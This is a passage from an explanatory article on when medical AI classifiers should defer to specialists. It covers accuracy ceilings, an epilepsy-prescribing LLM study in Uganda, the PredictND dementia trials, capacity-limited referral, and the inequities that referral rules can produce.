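The example also shows why entropy is a poor guide when one kind of error is worse than the other. NITROGEN's entropy limit of 0.9 withholds an answer when the probability is between about 32% and 68%, so the program would answer "no" for all 1,000 patients and miss all 80 with the condition. The rural clinic's rule would refer the 200 patients at 30%, and the specialist would find 60 of the 80.

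### Too few right answers to select from

A more basic limit applies even to a perfect measure of confidence. Deferral selects among a classifier's answers and can't create correct ones. Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *One Score, Two Decisions*, express this as a ceiling:

accuracy among patients answered ≤ overall accuracy / share answered

If a classifier is right for 70% of patients and a clinic wants 95% accuracy, it can answer for at most 0.70/0.95, or 74%, of them. To reach that share, it would have to refer nearly all the patients it gets wrong. Jiang and colleagues tested language models on records of 2,000 patients with genetic diseases. For the rarest diseases, eight small models put the right diagnosis first in at most 4.6% of cases, so their accuracy on the tenth of cases they were most certain about could be at most 46%. The strongest models tested were right in 16% to 22%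 of cases, so this limit did not restrict their accuracy on their most certain tenth.

The paper also distinguishes whether the leading diagnosis is right from whether any diagnosis on the list is right, although one confidence score is often used to judge both. The gap between the two highest scores helped with the first question, but it was a poor guide to the second on other tasks, where the researchers could remove the right answer from the list. A dementia classifier that chooses among four diagnoses may score Alzheimer's far above the other three even when a patient's memory problems come from a thyroid disorder. Hu describes a separate kind of rejection for cases that lie far from every known group, and a clinic would need something like it in addition to the two thresholds.

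### Epilepsy prescriptions in Uganda

The closest test of deferral for places with few specialists is a study of epilepsy. In *Teaching LLMs to Recommend and Defer in Underrepresented Epilepsy Care*, Rajesh, Sharma and colleagues (2026) used a language model to predict which medicines Ugandan doctors had prescribed to children with the disease. The model's input was the doctors' notes from the current and earlier visits and any previous prescriptions.

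Without preparation, the model tended to follow Western prescribing habits. The researchers therefore had it compare its predictions with real prescriptions for 50 patients and write down recurring lessons. Each round of learning produced a new set of instructions. To measure confidence, they ran each new case with five of these sets and combined the answers, counting the sets that had done best on 20 other patients more heavily. A prescription ranked first under all five sets received a high probability. The method resembles an ensemble of neural networks, but with different instructions instead of different weights.

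They tested it on other patients from the same group (cohort A) and on a second group (cohort B):

| Visits answered | Agreement with doctor, cohort A | Agreement with doctor, cohort B |
|---|---|---|
| All | 70% | 75% |
| Most confident half | 90% | 95% |
| Most confident quarter | 96% | 99% |

For every 100 visits in cohort A, 30 predictions differed from the doctor's prescription, and about 25 of those 30 were in the less confident half. Ranking by confidence was therefore useful for choosing which patients to refer, and it worked just as well in the cohort that supplied no training data.

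The probabilities themselves were less reliable. The paper reports agreement with the doctor's choice above several confidence thresholds, so the agreement between thresholds can be calculated by subtraction. Predictions with a confidence between 85% and 90% matched the doctor's choice only about 75% of the time in cohort A and about 82% in cohort B. A clinic that relied on the stated 85% would make the same mistake as in the rural clinic example, though a smaller one. This overconfidence would do no harm if the clinic just sent the less confident half of its cases to a specialist.

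Rajesh and colleagues chose the thresholds after the fact, on the test data, and did not try the system in a working clinic. They also scored its agreement with the prescriber, not whether the child's seizures stopped. Doctors in Uganda sometimes prescribe what is available or affordable, and a model that copies their choices will reflect the same constraints. The records came from referral centres with specialist neurologists, so the results may not apply to the generalists who most need help.

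### How doctors responded to a tool in memory clinics

The referral rule depends on staff acting on the probability. Two trials of PredictND, a decision-support tool for dementia, show how doctors used a similar output. The tool compares each patient's test results with those of Alzheimer's patients and healthy people and combines them into an index from 0 to 1, which is not a calibrated probability.

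In *Impact of a clinical decision support tool on prediction of progression*, Bruun, Frederiksen and colleagues (2019) followed 429 patients at four European memory clinics. Of these, 199 had MCI and 230 had memory complaints but normal test results. A doctor predicted whether each patient's condition would get worse, then predicted again with the tool, typically about four weeks later. Over an average of 1.7 years, 84 patients got worse.

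| | Doctor | Doctor with tool | Tool alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all 429 patients | 76% | 77% | 79% |
| Sensitivity | 67% | 60% | 63% |
| Specificity | 79% | 81% | 83% |
| Accuracy, 203 clear-cut patients | 90% | 93% | 96% |

The doctors changed their prediction for 56 patients, correctly for 29 and wrongly for 27, so accuracy rose only slightly. The published percentages imply that missed cases rose from 28 to 34 while false alarms fell from 73 to 65. If a missed case is given a weight of 10 and a false alarm a weight of 5, the weighted total of errors would have risen from 645 to 665. A difference that small could easily be due to chance, but it shows that higher accuracy does not always mean better decisions.

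The doctors' confidence rose by an average of 4 points on a scale from 0 to 100. It rose more for correct predictions than for wrong ones, which is encouraging. But the gain looks less useful on the doctors' other rating of their confidence, as low, moderate or high. When that rating went up, 78% of the predictions were right, almost the same as the 77% for all patients. When it went down, 66% were right, so a drop in the rating was more informative than a rise.

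In the clear-cut cases, where the index was at most 0.2 or at least 0.8, the doctors would have done better to follow the tool more often. The tool alone was right for 96% of these patients, while doctors who had seen its result were right for 93%. The 27 wrong changes suggest that doctors also sometimes trusted the tool too much. Neither trial tested over-reliance directly, for example by showing doctors advice the researchers knew to be wrong.

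In the second trial, *Impact of a Clinical Decision Support Tool on Dementia Diagnostics* (2019), doctors had to name the disease causing each patient's symptoms. The results for the 747 patients with complete follow-up were much the same as in the first trial. Doctors changed 13% of their diagnoses, accuracy did not change significantly, and confidence rose by 3 points.

In the Swedish blood test study, by contrast, the accuracy of primary care physicians rose from 65% to 93%. The results probably differ because the blood test gave doctors new information, while PredictND mostly reorganised results they already had. The PredictND doctors also worked in memory clinics. A GP with less experience has more to gain from such a tool but is less able to notice when it is wrong. *Dementia care research and psychosocial factors* describes a planned study, PROMINENT, of a tool that gives doctors a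 probability for the diagnosis. It will also take place in memory clinics, seven in total, so it may not show how staff without a specialist would respond to the tool.

### When there are too few appointments

The rural clinic's rule refers everyone between 10% and 80%, but the specialist may not have room for them all. Suppose six patients fall in that range and the clinic has three appointments. The saving from a referral is the cost of the best decision on the spot minus the referral cost of 1:

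| Probability | Cost of deciding on the spot | Saving from referral |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 25% | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| 35% | 3.25 | 2.25 |
| 50% | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| 65% | 1.75 | 0.75 |
| 75% | 1.25 | 0.25 |

The clinic should refer the patients at 25%, 35% and 50%. If it chose the three closest to 50%, it would refer the patient at 65% instead of the one at 25%, and save less. When costs are unequal, the clinic therefore can't rank patients by uncertainty alone. The most valuable referrals are patients whose probability is near one third, and the clinic needs calibrated probabilities to find them.

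Treating the penalty for a referral as 2 instead of 1 gives the same answer and moves the thresholds to 20% and 60%. The extra 1, which economists call a shadow price, represents the benefit that another patient loses when this one takes the appointment. *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (Wu, Kher and Smyth, 2026) proves that a rule of this form is the best possible when each person or program can take only a fixed share of the cases.

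Their result also changes which patients should go first. If the specialist can make mistakes, appointments should go to the patients for whom the specialist has the largest advantage over the classifier, and these aren't always the patients with the least certain predictions. A classifier may give a patient with MCI a 50% chance of progression, and the specialist may not do much better. Another patient may have a more confident prediction but also have hallucinations, which the scan doesn't show and a neurologist would recognise as a sign of Lewy body dementia. Referring the second patient may be more useful.

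Wu and colleagues also describe software that learns these advantages as it goes. It adds a penalty when the expert has received more than the agreed share of cases, and reduces the penalty as that excess falls. The main version receives immediate feedback on whether each prediction was right. The method could in principle use delayed outcomes, but a memory clinic may wait years for them, and by then the specialist or the software may have changed.

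A remote consultation could make referral cheaper. Suppose an in-person visit costs 3 and is always right, while a video consultation costs 1 and has a sensitivity and specificity of 90%. For a patient with a 50% probability of Alzheimer's, the expected cost is 3 for the visit, 2.5 for a diagnosis on the spot and 1.75 for the video consultation. The range of probabilities that justify referral would widen from 30–40% to 16–64%. This result depends on how much accuracy the specialist loses by not examining the patient in person. For the same patient, video would still be the best choice if sensitivity and specificity were 85%, but not if they were 75%.

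### Unequal referral

A rule that minimises total cost can treat patients unequally. For example, two patients may have the same 60% probability, but a referral costs 1 for the one in town and 3 for the one who lives a day's journey away. The first sees a specialist, while the second gets a diagnosis on the spot with a 40% chance of being wrong. Both decisions minimise the cost, but the remote patient bears far more of the risk. A health service could reduce the gap by paying for transport or reserving appointments for distant patients.

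Miscalibration can produce a less visible inequality. Suppose a classifier gives 100 patients a probability of 85%, and 85 of them have Alzheimer's, so it appears calibrated. Eighty of the patients resemble the training sample and have a true risk of 90%. The other 20 belong to a group that the training sample largely left out, and their true risk is 65%. The clinic diagnoses all 100 with Alzheimer's without referring them. That is the right decision for the 80, but 7 of the other 20 receive a false diagnosis.

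*Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) lists several risks of deferral, including error rates that differ between subgroups, over-reliance on imperfect experts, and unclear accountability when a person and a program share a decision. It does not measure these risks.

To detect the problem, a clinic has to compare the groups' error rates among patients it does not refer, as well as their referral rates. If the clinic recalibrated the probabilities separately for the two groups, it would refer all 20 patients in the smaller group and none of the 80 in the larger group. Referral rates would become more unequal, and the smaller group would wait longer for an answer, but its 7 false diagnoses would be avoided.
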